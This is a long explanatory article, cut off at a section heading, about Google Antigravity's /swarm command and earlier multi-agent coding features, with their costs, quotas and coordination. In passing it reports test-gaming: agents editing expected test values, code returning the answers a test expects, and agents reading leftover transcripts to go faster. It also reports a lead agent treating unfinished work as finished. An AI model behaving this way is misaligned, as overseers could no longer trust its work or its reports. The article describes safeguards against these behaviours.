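# Google Antigravity's /swarm: launching a team of coding agents from one prompt

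## What Antigravity is, and why a coding tool would use several agents

/swarm is a slash command (an instruction that begins with "/") in Antigravity, Google's environment for writing software with AI agents. According to Google's documentation page for the command, *Swarm (/swarm)*, it turns one task description into a team of named agents that split the work, do it in parallel and communicate on a shared message board while a verifier checks the results. Google released it as a preview in November 2026. The possible benefits and drawbacks of a team depend on what a single agent does and where it runs into trouble.

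### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. If asked to fix a program, it can write a fix, but it can't open the program's files or check whether the fix works. An agent is the same model running in a loop with tools. Antigravity's agents can read and edit files, run commands, search the web and operate a browser, according to *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026).

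The tools also work through text. A program called a harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model replies with a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens it, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again.

Copes uses a small example, a web page for runners. The runner enters a distance and a finish time, and the page shows the pace. Suppose that the page gives the pace per kilometre and the user wants it per mile as well. A run might go like this:

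1. The agent reads the project. It finds the file that does the calculation, the file that lays out the page, and the tests, which are short programs that compare the calculator's output with known right answers.
2. It makes a plan: add a conversion, add a line to the page, and add a test. A runner who covers 10 km in 50 minutes runs 5:00 per kilometre, which should come out as 8:03 per mile.
3. It edits the files.
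4. It runs the tests, and the new one fails. The code cuts off the fraction of a second instead of rounding it, and gives 8:02.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the rounding and runs the tests again. They pass.
6. It opens the page in a browser, types in a distance and a time, and checks that the new line appears.
7. The user looks through the changes and keeps them or sends the agent back.

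Steps 3 to 6 repeat until everything works or the agent needs something from the user. One agent is enough for a job of this size.

### Antigravity since November 2025

Google announced Antigravity on 18 November 2025, alongside its model Gemini 3 Pro, according to TechBriefly's *google launches antigravity for gemini 3 pro* (2025). It was a free preview for Windows, macOS and Linux, and it also ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's launch post (2025) said users could work in an ordinary code editor with AI help or in the "Manager Surface", a screen from which they could start several agents and watch them work in different projects. Antigravity could therefore run agents side by side from launch, but in the uses Google described, the user assigned each agent its job.

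The launch post also introduced Artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which an agent produces so that a person can check its work without reading a log of every step. A user can comment on an Artifact, and the agent incorporates the comment while it keeps working.

The manager then became a product of its own. Google launched Antigravity 2.0 at its developer conference on 19 May 2026, a date that comes from MCP Directory's *Antigravity 2.0*, and the name "Antigravity" has covered several things since. Copes, who admits that the names are confusing, separates three:

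- The Antigravity app is a desktop program for conversations with agents. It has no code editor. This is Antigravity 2.0, and by Copes's account it gets most of Google's effort.
- The Antigravity IDE (integrated development environment, the usual term for a full code editor) keeps the agent in a side panel. It suits people who want to see each edit and accept or reject it line by line.
- The Antigravity CLI (command-line interface) is the same agent in a text terminal, under the command `agy`. It can also run on a remote machine that has no screen.

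Google also offers extensions that add Antigravity to other companies' editors, and a Python library, the SDK, for developers who want to build their own agents. *Choosing your surface* (Astrum and Schlangen, 2026) explains that the app, the IDE, the CLI and the SDK all use the same harness, so the choice among them depends mostly on how a person likes to work.

The models have changed faster than the tool. Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 series, rolled out on 13 October 2026 (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, and Hydrogen and Neon followed by 18 November.

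In the desktop app, the project's files stay on the user's computer and commands run there, but the model runs elsewhere. Copes notes that Antigravity sends the user's prompts and the relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user picks a Claude model. Version 2.29 added remote agents that work in the cloud, as reported in HelenTech's *Google Antigravity 2.29 が公開。クラウドで動くリモートエージェントと音声モードを追加*. Developers who use the SDK can instead run a smaller Google model, Gemma 4 26B, on their own machine. Kotwani and Mullen (2026), in *Introducing Support for Local AI Models in the Antigravity SDK*, recommend this to people whose code must stay on their premises.

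### Tokens, quota and worktrees

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies measure and charge for model use in tokens. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) gives Google's introductory rates for Carbon as $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The request, the files an agent has opened, the test output, and the agent's own earlier steps all have to fit in this window.

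Subscribers pay a flat monthly price for a quota, an amount of model use within a set period. Google AI Ultra, the plan that brought Carbon to Antigravity users, costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the United States, and the more expensive version has higher limits. If an agent uses many tokens, these users are therefore more likely to run out of quota early than to get a surprise bill.

Most software projects are kept in a Git repository, a folder of files together with a history of changes to them. A worktree is an additional working copy of the repository in its own folder, so two agents can edit their own copies of a file without overwriting each other's work. Merging combines the separate changes. Git does this automatically when the changes are in different places in the code. When two copies have changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops and leaves the conflict for a person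 or an agent to resolve.

Antigravity lets users choose between local mode and worktree mode. In local mode, an agent works directly on the user's folder, which is quick and convenient. In worktree mode, each conversation gets a new worktree, so the user's folder stays unchanged and subagents (helpers an agent starts for side tasks) don't interfere with each other. CBINEWS's *上手Antigravity 2* (2026) presents this as a choice between fast-and-rough and slow-and-right.

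### Where one agent runs into trouble

Now replace the pace calculator with a project of several thousand files and a request that touches a few hundred of them.

The context window is the most obvious problem. The whole project doesn't fit in it, and as the agent works, it fills up with old test output and files that no longer matter. Eventually the harness has to drop or summarise some of this, and a decision from the first hour may be lost by the tenth. Google's /teamwork, another Antigravity command for teams of agents, gives each agent only the files and tools its part requires. According to KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), this is meant to keep the context from drifting on tasks that last several days.

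Several agents can also work faster than one. An agent works one step at a time, so if the tests take ten minutes, a lone agent may spend those ten minutes waiting. A team can look into different parts of the project in that time.

Another reason to use several agents is so that one can check another's work. In the pace example, the same agent wrote both the code and the test. When the test expected 8:03 and the code returned 8:02, the agent corrected the code, but it could just as easily have made the test pass by changing the expected answer to 8:02. KIberblick describes safeguards in /teamwork against this, and against an agent replacing a part that the code depends on with an empty placeholder. The developer of opencode-swarm, a third-party plugin described on Ecosyste.ms, complains that most AI coding tools let a model write code and then ask the same model whether the code is good,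 and that they miss too much this way.

A second agent starts with a fresh context, without the chain of reasoning that led the first agent to its mistake, which probably helps somewhat. But if both agents run on the same model, they may well miss the same errors. KIberblick reports a different safeguard for large code migrations in /teamwork. The new code has to pass the project's original tests, which the agents are not allowed to change. A lone agent could work under that rule too, so part of the benefit people credit to agent teams comes from the protected tests.

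### What splitting the work costs

Each worker starts with an empty context. If four workers need to understand how the project stores its data, each one reads the same files, and the user pays for that reading four times or uses four times as much quota on it.

A team doesn't necessarily use more tokens than one agent. A model keeps no memory between calls, so it has to process the whole conversation again at every step, and long conversations get expensive. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, a single agent's model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10.1 million tokens. Four workers who take 25 steps each process about 2.6 million in total. The workers could therefore reread a lot of the same material before the team became more expensive than the single agent. Doubleword's *agent swarm*, a vendor's guide to the technique, goes further and calls short individual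 contexts "the whole cost story".

The example overstates the single agent's disadvantage, at least at Google's prices. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* lists a 95% discount for cached input, which is text that the service has recently processed and kept. Most of what a long conversation resends is text of this kind. If all of it counts as cached, the disadvantage shrinks from roughly four to one to roughly two to one, even before counting the coordinator, the verifier or any duplicated reading. The example also assumes that the task splits neatly into quarters, which real tasks seldom do.

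Edits can collide as well. Worktrees stop agents from overwriting each other while they work, but their changes can still conflict at the merge. The conflicts Git doesn't detect are harder to deal with than the ones it does. For example, one worker might change the pace function to return seconds instead of minutes, while another, in a different file, writes a new chart that expects minutes. Because the two changes touch no common line, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the chart is wrong by a factor of sixty. Only a test that covers both pieces together, or a careful reviewer, will catch the error.

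The workers could have avoided this by telling each other, but every message takes up space in the context of each agent that reads it. On a board that everybody reads, doubling the team doubles both the number of posts (if each agent posts as often as before) and the number of readers, so the total reading quadruples. Five agents that each post twenty messages of 200 tokens add 20,000 tokens to every context, which is tolerable, but fifty agents would add 200,000.

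These overheads depend a good deal on how well the team is designed. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared older and newer versions of the agent swarms at Cursor, a company that makes a rival coding tool, by having them build the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Design can't do much to speed up work that has to happen in order, though. In the migration method that KIberblick describes, agents migrate a module only once the modules it depends on compile, so some agents have to wait for others to finish. Suppose a job would take one agent ten hours, and four of those hours are steps that each need the previous step's result. Six agents who divide the rest perfectly would still take five hours, half as long as one agent.

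A tool can also have one agent check another's work without having agents write code in parallel. The opencode-swarm plugin gives planning, coding, review and testing to separate agents but never lets them change the code at the same time, which avoids conflicting edits but gives up most of the speed. /swarm runs its workers in parallel and adds a verifier, so it also has to merge their work and handle messages between agents.

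## Agent teams in coding tools before November 2026

In the first version of Antigravity, the user assigned the work and had to relay any information between agents. Over the following year, Google and its competitors gave both jobs to the agents.

### Subagents and parallel attempts

Coding tools had subagents before they had agent teams. The harness gives an agent a tool that starts another agent. The first agent writes a task description, and the harness opens a new conversation with an empty context. The subagent works there until it has an answer, and only that answer goes back to the first agent.

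Suppose an agent needs to know where a project sets its date format. If it reads sixty files of 2,000 tokens each, 120,000 tokens of mostly useless text stay in its context for the rest of the job. A subagent can read the same files and return only a two-sentence answer.

Chatbot companies also began to run several agents at once, but for hard questions rather than big projects. Grok 4 Heavy, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, has several agents work on the same question and compare answers. Meta added a similar option, Contemplating mode, with its model Muse Spark in April 2026. In both, the benefit comes from making more than one attempt rather than from dividing the work.

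### Kimi's Agent Swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot released Agent Swarm in January 2026 with its model Kimi K2.5. A main agent divides a request among up to 100 subagents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Moonshot raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps with Kimi K2.6 in April.

Many agent teams rely on a prompt that tells an ordinary model how to manage. Moonshot instead trained the main agent to delegate, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The subagents' model stayed fixed during this training, so the main agent could only improve its score by managing them better. The main agent tended to fall back on doing everything itself, one step at a time, so Moonshot gave it a bonus for starting subagents, then phased the bonus out so that the agent wouldn't start them needlessly.

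Moonshot also measured the length of a job in a way that rewards dividing the work well. For each stage, it counted only the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, although the agents took 53 in total. The main agent can lower that count by breaking up the 30-step piece, but not by splitting the shorter ones.

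Moonshot reported that Agent Swarm finished work up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with Agent Swarm. However, a single agent that cleared old material out of its context scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement was available without a team. These web research results are also little evidence about coding, because two edits can conflict in a way that two searches can't.

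### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent, already had subagents when Anthropic added agent teams on 5 February 2026. Osmani (2026) described the feature in detail the same day in *Claude Code Swarms*. Developers had already found the unreleased feature inside the program, and some had built their own versions from subagents and scripts. Osmani attributes the demand to a familiar failure, in which a single agent reworking the login system across three services gets perhaps 60% of the way before its context deteriorates.

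A team consists of a lead, which is the session the user is already talking to, and teammates, each of which is a full Claude Code session with its own context window. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a job goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks for a team in ordinary language and can specify how many teammates to start and which model they should use.
2. The lead writes a shared list of tasks, including which tasks depend on which, and starts the teammates. Each teammate gets the project's standing instructions and a briefing from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user.
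3. The lead assigns tasks, or teammates claim them. A lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task, and nobody can claim a task until the ones it depends on are complete.
4. Teammates message each other by name while they work.
5. A teammate that finishes a task takes the next open one. When it stops, it sends the lead its final answer.
6. The lead combines the results.

Each message goes to one recipient, so a teammate has to send a separate copy to each of the others to reach the whole team. Addressing messages individually keeps irrelevant ones out of the other teammates' contexts, but the sender has to work out who needs the information. In the earlier example of a pace function that switches from minutes to seconds, the worker that makes the change may have nothing in its context about another worker writing a chart.

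Anthropic recommends teams for tasks such as finding the unknown cause of a bug. Five teammates can each investigate a different theory and try to disprove the others', while a single agent tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. This makes sense, but it's advice rather than a measured result. For sequential tasks, or those that involve repeatedly working on the same files, Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents.

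A teammate retries when a call to the model fails, but other errors may stop it, and the user then has to give it new instructions or start a replacement. The lead sometimes treats the work as finished while tasks are still open. Teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each one separate files.

Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates, far fewer than Moonshot's hundred, and giving each five or six tasks. Token use grows in proportion to the number of teammates. Teammates can't start their own teams, which Osmani takes to be a deliberate protection against runaway costs and loss of human oversight.

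The design has changed since February. At first, the user could require a teammate to submit a plan, which the lead would approve or send back. Claude Code now approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without a review by the lead, although the usual permission prompts still apply to the teammate's edits and commands. Subagents have also become more like teammates. Osmani wrote that subagents could not talk to each other, but those that Claude has named now can. Once a user turns agent teams on, a named subagent starts as a teammate, so a team can form without anyone asking for one. The feature is still experimental and off by default.

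### Subagents come to Antigravity

In *Antigravity sub agents*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one Antigravity user was staying with Claude Code because Antigravity lacked subagents, agent teams and hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at certain points in an agent's work). Another liked Antigravity's plans and other Artifacts but wanted specialised agents for different parts of development.

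Google added subagents and hooks with Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May 2026. The main agent starts the subagents, several at once if the task allows it, and collects their results. The user doesn't need a special command. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (Seroter, 2026) describes a small job of this kind. In a Google Cloud demonstration, the presenter gave a single rambling voice prompt, and Antigravity started several subagents, including one for testing and one for deployment, to build a multilingual note-taking app.

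With ordinary subagents, the main agent must detect a failure and decide whether to retry. This works for a ninety-second job but is much less reliable over many hours, when the main agent's context fills up and any of dozens of subagents can hang.

### /teamwork-preview

Google's answer to this, released the same day, was /teamwork-preview. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) explains that the command runs on the same subagents, background tasks and hooks that everyone else had. It adds many thousands of lines of prompts that organise the subagents into a kind of company.

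The user types the command and describes the goal. An agent called the sentinel turns the description into a brief, starts a manager and supervises the job. Google calls the manager "the Orchestrator", but it is unrelated to the model-switching option that Google released in November. The manager breaks the brief into milestones and gives the work to specialists. An explorer studies the requirements and earlier logs and proposes a strategy. A worker writes the code and runs the tests, a reviewer reads the changes, and a critic tries to break them. The sentinel and the manager never write code.

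Subagents record their progress in files. A timer checks these files at intervals, and if one hasn't changed for too long, the sentinel shuts down the stuck agent and starts a replacement. Reports accumulate in the manager's context, so after starting a certain number of subagents, it writes the state of the project to handoff files, starts a successor with the same goals and permissions, and shuts itself down.

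There is also an auditor, which looks for cheating, such as code that returns the answer a test expects without doing the calculation. The manager can't finish the job without a final audit. Google had run into this problem the first time its agents built an operating system from start to finish. They were suspiciously fast, and it turned out they had been reading conversations from earlier attempts that Google had forgotten to delete.

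Google cleared the old conversations, added safeguards and ran the job again. The agents built a basic operating system from one prompt, and it could run FreeDoom, a free game based on Doom. This run used 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and would have cost $916.92 at the prices developers pay. MCP Directory says it took 12 hours, or about 21 calls a minute.

The agents used more than 2.6 billion tokens, an average of about 170,000 per call, so the typical context was long even with 93 subagents. About 339 million of the tokens were new input, and most of the rest were presumably cached text that the model processed again.

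Google acknowledged that computer science students often build simple operating systems, that there is plenty of public code to copy from, and that this one lacked basics such as floating-point arithmetic. It then tried a task closer to research, and a team of agents successfully reproduced a small version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself. Both projects are decent evidence that a team can complete a very long job without human intervention. But Google didn't report how far a single agent would have got. It compared only models, and reported that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro could not build the operating system.

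At launch, the command was available only with Gemini models and only on the $200-a-month Ultra plan. Google had just split Ultra into two plans, and the new $100 plan didn't include the command. Google warned that even $200 subscribers could expect to use up a week's quota in a couple of tasks, or partway through the first. When the quota ran out, the team would stop, and the user could buy more credits and tell it to continue. The agents ran on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake while they worked.

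Google later opened the preview to all paid plans. Varun Mohan of the Antigravity team announced the change, mentioning users' projects with more than 100 subagents and adding another warning about token use.

### Early users

Some people paying for /teamwork-preview couldn't find it. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a forum thread from around the start of June, a user called Desmack quoted Google's promise of "built-in error recovery, automatic retries, and coordination logic" and asked why the command didn't work on an Ultra account. Desmack wasn't sure whether their Australian subscription was the right version of Ultra. The command then appeared in the menu without explanation from Google.

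Desmack tried it on the difficult job of reworking a system that splits a language model's calculations between a computer's main processor and graphics chip. The team left about 50 text files in the working folder, ran excessive tests, kept rechecking its own decisions and made little progress. Desmack then gave Antigravity the same instructions without the command, and it started some subagents and finished the work.

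This is one user's account of one job in the first weeks of a preview, so we can't infer much from it about how often teams fail. The files Desmack complains about are documents, briefings and progress files, which sound like the ones the team needs to detect stuck agents and replace its manager. If so, the clutter was a side effect of the recovery system, and Desmack's request for a separate folder was sensible.

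Other users could see the command but not run it. In */teamwork-preview command not working*, Ultra subscribers report getting an error whenever the main agent tried to start a subagent, because Antigravity could not find a valid model for it. One person got the same error with two settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.6. The command had worked for another user three days earlier. Since the team consists of ordinary subagents, the whole feature fails if they can't start, and the sentinel can't restart agents that never started.

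The person who opened *Comments on the new /teamwork-preview?* was also unsure what the command was for, and asked how to give the team a task, whether the subagents would use the model selected in the menu, and how the command differed from /goal, another Antigravity command.

### /boost, and the end of the preview

/boost is a smaller tool for everyday programming. The user types the command with a problem in the app or the terminal. Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* describes three phases: the agents settle on a goal and a strategy, work and verify in parallel, then combine their findings into one result.

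Google recommends /boost for algorithms, hard-to-trace bugs, complicated restructuring of code, and race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run in the wrong order. These problems can be hard even when the fix is three lines long, so there may be little work to divide among agents. It helps to follow several lines of reasoning and check them against one another. If one agent attributes lost data to the database and another to the code that saves the file, a test that reproduces the bug can show which is right. In this respect /boost is more like Grok Heavy than /teamwork-preview.

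Both /boost and /teamwork are older than 13 November 2026, the date KIberblick gives for their introduction. Google's page on /boost dates from version 2.11.0 of the app and already lists /teamwork-preview in its menu. The app had reached version 2.21.1 by 7 October, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*, so /boost must have appeared before then.

In October, Google was showing uses for the preview beyond programming. *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes* (Fraga, 2026) lists translating websites and making 3D models alongside coding. Translation should suit a team well, since agents can work on different pages independently as long as they use the same terminology.

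Fraga's article of 15 October still uses the name Teamwork Preview. Google had dropped "Preview" by 13 November, when it published research results under the title *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*.

### How the designs differ

| Design | Who splits the work | How agents communicate | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity subagents | The main agent | Each reports to the agent that started it | The conversation with the main agent |
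| /teamwork-preview | A manager that writes no code | Reports to the manager, progress files and handoff files | An ordinary Antigravity conversation, plus the team's files |
| Claude Code agent teams | The lead, though teammates can choose their next task | Direct messages and a shared task list | A panel of teammates, each with a transcript the user can open |
| Kimi Agent Swarm | A main agent trained to delegate | Each reports to the main agent | The main agent's combined answer |

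/boost, Grok Heavy and Contemplating mode don't fit the table well, because their agents mostly work on the same problem instead of separate pieces.

When all communication goes through a main agent, it can notice that two pieces of work don't fit together, but only if the subagents report the relevant details. It also has to read every report, which is why the manager in /teamwork-preview needs successors. Claude Code's direct messages between teammates spare the lead some of that reading, but a warning may go to the wrong teammate or to nobody. Google's /swarm uses a shared message board instead.

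The designs also differ in how much attention they need from the user. In Claude Code, a user can open any teammate's transcript, message that teammate directly, or stop it with one key. Permission requests appear in the lead's session, and one teammate can't approve another's. Anthropic advises users to check in regularly, because a team left alone for too long may waste a lot of work.

/teamwork-preview was for people who wanted to hand over a job and leave. Google acknowledged in May that this needs a different interface from a back-and-forth conversation, and that Antigravity still used one interface for both.

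## The release of /swarm with Gemini 4 Carbon, 9 and 10 November 2026

Google announced /swarm on 10 November 2026, the day it released its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying customers. Press reports mostly covered the model and its price, with a sentence or two about /swarm. Google made different claims about the model and the command, and may not have offered both to the same people.

### From a restricted model to a public one

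Carbon first appeared in late October. Google published benchmark results that led the industry at the time, but restricted the model to selected cybersecurity defenders (people who protect computer systems from attack) through a programme called Fairwind. A model that is good at finding security holes can also help attackers, so Google presumably wanted to give defenders a head start. Franzen reports that Fairwind also offers a specialised version of Carbon with fewer guardrails, which was still available there after the public release.

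Antigravity's changelog, as copied by Releasebot, lists two versions of the app dated 9 November. Version 2.30.0 added a simpler layout for research and writing and finished the rollout of remote agents. Version 2.31.0 added /swarm. The command comes first in that entry's heading, ahead of a font size setting, but the summary underneath covers the font size, plugin panels and browser downloads, but not /swarm.

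On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place from Carbon on a general intelligence index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. So by the time most customers could use Carbon, its main selling point was its price.

The public announcement followed at 16:00 UTC on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers", and Google published a separate post for developers at the same time.

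Users may not have been able to run /swarm on 9 November. Releasebot first recorded version 2.30.0 on 10 November and version 2.31.0 on 11 November, although both entries have the earlier date. This is weak evidence, because Releasebot often picks up entries a day or more late. Still, Google may have finished the version on the 9th and released it with the announcement, so 10 November is the safer date for the public release.

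### What Google said about /swarm

The summaries of Google's two main posts are about the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) calls Carbon "our strongest model" and singles out cybersecurity and "long-horizon capabilities", the ability to keep working on a task with many steps.

Google explained the purpose of /swarm most clearly in *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, published on 12 November, which describes the command as a way of "tackling massive, multi-worktree engineering tasks with parallel agent teams". This is narrower than the one-sentence description in Google's documentation, which would fit a job of any size.

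Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), which links to Google's Antigravity blog post on Carbon, reports that developers can watch the agents' progress in real time. It also says that a swarm can mix models, with Carbon planning the whole project and faster models building the parts in parallel. Franzen mentions that the agents check one another's work. TecStudio's *Google libera Gemini 4 Carbon ao público e apresenta recurso de enxame* (2026), which credits The Verge, describes the feature as turning a single instruction into a coordinated team.

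These all describe how the feature works. Neither Keverenge nor TecStudio reports that Google claimed a swarm finishes sooner, costs less or makes fewer mistakes than a single agent.

Google cited first places for Carbon on CursorBench 4.0, a coding test, and on AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier of whether agents can complete assignments across business applications. TecStudio notes that Carbon was nevertheless behind Fable 5.2 in the benchmarks Google published, and that companies can choose tests that favour their own products. The two first places are results for the model, so even taken at face value they don't show whether five agents running on Carbon would do better than one.

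### What "preview" committed Google to

A preview is a feature that customers can use while the company is still working on it. The label means that the feature may change, and it doesn't commit the company to a date for a finished version. TecStudio reports that Google was "testing" /swarm.

The name of /teamwork-preview and the list of plans that included it both changed within six months. /swarm didn't replace that command. Google's documentation lists /swarm, /teamwork and /boost separately, so by mid-November Antigravity had three ways to put several agents on a problem, in addition to ordinary subagents.

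It is unclear whether /swarm was still a preview in early December. The label comes from a launch banner on Google's website, "Gemini 4 Carbon and /swarm (preview)", which Google soon replaced with one about Orchestrator, the model-switching option. Google's post of 12 November mentions /swarm without the label, but the feature is unlikely to have left preview after two days. Antigravity had reached version 2.35.1 by the time Copes updated his guide on 1 December, so Google could have changed the feature's status in any of several releases.

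### What Carbon is for, and why Google paired it with agent teams

According to Keverenge, Google still recommends Gemini 4 Argon, the earlier model, for most programming and knowledge work. Carbon uses more tokens to explore a problem and check its answers, so it suits jobs such as debugging a fault that runs through several parts of an app. TecStudio also lists open-ended scientific research as a suitable use.

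In a swarm, a model built for long tasks should help most as the coordinator, the agent that leads the others. The coordinator has to keep track of the whole plan from start to finish, while a worker may need to keep track of only one part of the project for an hour. This fits Keverenge's account, in which Carbon does the design and faster models do the pieces. A model that can stay on track through a very long task by itself does, however, have less need of a team.

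Cost is another reason to mix models. At Carbon's December price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $60 if Carbon does everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a cheaper Google model, which Franzen lists at $0.75 and $3.75. If Flash handles four-fifths of the tokens and Carbon handles the rest, the job costs $21, with $12 for Carbon and $9 for Flash.

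The example assumes that the cheaper model needs no more tokens than Carbon would for the same work and that nobody has to correct its mistakes. Franzen, writing about models in general, notes that a model with a lower token price can cost more overall because of the number of tokens, retries and human corrections it needs. In a swarm, some of those corrections would come from the verifier and would also use tokens.

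/swarm was released with Gemini 4 Carbon but doesn't require it. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* mentions a user who made a glowing, interactive web graphic using /swarm with Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released later in November.

### Who could use them

Google AI Ultra subscribers got Carbon in Antigravity, in the Gemini app and in AI Mode (the chatbot version of Google Search), where it has daily usage limits. Google gave no date for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans. Developers and businesses could also pay for the model directly, without an Ultra subscription.

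Ultra comes in two versions, 5x and 20x, and 20x costs twice as much as 5x. If both names refer to the same baseline, 20x gives four times the usage for double the price, which would make it a much better deal for anyone who runs swarms often.

It is less clear which plans included /swarm. Keverenge and TecStudio both write that Ultra unlocks Carbon in Antigravity, but neither names a plan when describing /swarm. The example with Neon shows that access to the command doesn't have to depend on access to Carbon. Google could therefore have offered /swarm on cheaper plans from the start, but the example doesn't show that it did. In reports on the launch, "Ultra only" is best read as referring to Carbon.

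### The five-hour and weekly quotas

Fortune (2025) reported during Antigravity's first preview that users' usage limits refreshed every five hours. By May 2026 subscribers also had weekly limits. On Google's developer forum, a "signature campaign" against a weekly limit for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Pro plan, which is cheaper than Ultra, had drawn 90 replies by the end of that month.

A user who hits a five-hour limit waits a few hours at most, but one who uses up a weekly quota may have to wait days. Where both limits apply, a refreshed five-hour allowance doesn't help someone who has already used up the weekly quota.

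Suppose, with invented numbers, that each five-hour allowance is a tenth of the weekly quota. A person who works with one agent and uses half the allowance in each of two periods a day uses 10% of the weekly quota daily and has 30% left at the end of the week. A swarm that uses every allowance in full reaches the weekly limit after ten periods, or about two days, and could be stopped in the middle of a job.

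Some users were complaining about quotas even before /swarm. In June, a Pro subscriber wrote on Google's forum that they had 55% of their weekly quota left with five days to go, a rate at which it would run out more than two days early. Another thread from the same week alleged "over-consumption" on the Ultra plan after an update. Forum posts like these come mostly from people with problems, so they don't show what a typical subscriber experienced. They also predate /swarm, so they can't show how much quota a swarm uses.

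In its post of 12 November, Google warned that using a frontier model with several parallel agents for every step of routine work "slows down your loop and burns frontier quota". The warning was part of the sales pitch for Orchestrator, so Google had a reason to stress it, but reserving swarms for big jobs is still useful advice.

### Carbon's price before and after 1 December

Developers who call Carbon from their own programs, through the API, pay by the token. Google's introductory price ran until 30 November and then doubled. Franzen and Keverenge give the same figures.

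| | Until 30 November | From 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $2 | $4 |
| Output, per million tokens | $10 | $20 |
| A job with 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output | $30 | $60 |
| Compared with Claude Fable 5.2's standard price | One quarter | One half |

Cached input is cheaper, so a real job that resends a long conversation would cost less than the table shows. TecStudio reports that Google put the introductory price at about a fifth of that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After the increase, it would be about two fifths.

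The increase doesn't change what an Ultra subscriber pays each month. Antigravity also has a pay-as-you-go option, which version 2.31.0 made easier to set up with a Google Cloud project. People who run swarms that way presumably do pay more, in proportion to Carbon's share of the work.

### Tens of thousands of swarms

Google reported on 12 November that "tens of thousands of swarms" had been launched in "just a couple of days". If that means at least 20,000 in two days, people started about seven swarms a minute. That is a lot of use for a new preview, and it suggests the command was reasonably easy to find, unlike /teamwork-preview in its first weeks.

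But the figure counts launches, and Google didn't say how many swarms finished their task or how many users kept the result. A swarm that stopped after a minute because of an error would presumably count, and so would the user's second and third attempts. A similar count for /teamwork-preview could have included every team that failed because it couldn't start its subagents.

The number of people who used the command is also unknown. Twenty thousand launches could come from 20,000 users who each tried it once, or from 2,000 who each ran it ten times. People who return to a feature have usually found it useful, but those who launch it once in the week of a release may only be curious.

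Google also said that the swarms were "pushing frontier intelligence on the hardest problems". The count doesn't support that claim either, because it doesn't distinguish between a migration of several thousand files and a small experiment. The later web graphic made with Neon shows that people also use /swarm for projects far smaller than the "massive" tasks Google had in mind.

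## How a swarm works, from the prompt to the finished code

The user types /swarm in an ordinary conversation and describes the job. The agent in that conversation becomes the coordinator, splits the task, and starts named workers and a verifier. The team works in parallel and communicates through a message board until the coordinator has a combined, tested result.

Suppose a company keeps the code for its online shop in one repository, divided into six packages: accounts, catalogue, payments, search, email and reports. Each package has its own folder and tests. All six use an old library for dates and times, and the user wants to switch them to a new one without changing what the shop does.

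### Splitting the job and naming the workers

The coordinator starts with everything the user has already said in the conversation. Someone who has spent half an hour discussing the date library with the agent can type /swarm without explaining it again.

The workers probably don't see that half-hour of conversation. In Claude Code, teammates receive a briefing and not the lead's conversation. Google has reason to do the same, since copying a long discussion to every worker would fill the contexts that a team is supposed to keep short. The workers therefore depend heavily on their briefings. For example, if the user mentioned that the payments package must keep storing times in UTC, the international reference time, and the coordinator leaves this out, the payments worker has no way of knowing it.

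The coordinator also has to find a good way to divide the work. One worker per package is the natural split here, because the packages have separate files and tests. Having one worker edit the code, another write tests and another update the documentation would be worse, because each would have to read all six packages and two of them would spend much of their time waiting for the edits.

Google's tutorial *Build a Multi-Language Code Auditor with Parallel Antigravity Agents* builds a similar team from ordinary subagents and splits the work by programming language. A coordinator maps the project's folders, detects which languages they contain, and assigns each language to a specialised subagent. Parts of a system written in different languages seldom share files, so the subagents can audit and test them at the same time without interfering with each other.

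The pieces should be about the same size too, because the job takes as long as the slowest piece. If search turns out to be twice as big as the other packages, the coordinator can add a worker partway through and give it half of search. The coordinator can also remove workers it no longer needs.

Every worker has a name so that the rest of the team can address it. In the shop, the coordinator might name the workers after their packages, so it would be clear which worker handles payments.

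### A shared folder or separate worktrees

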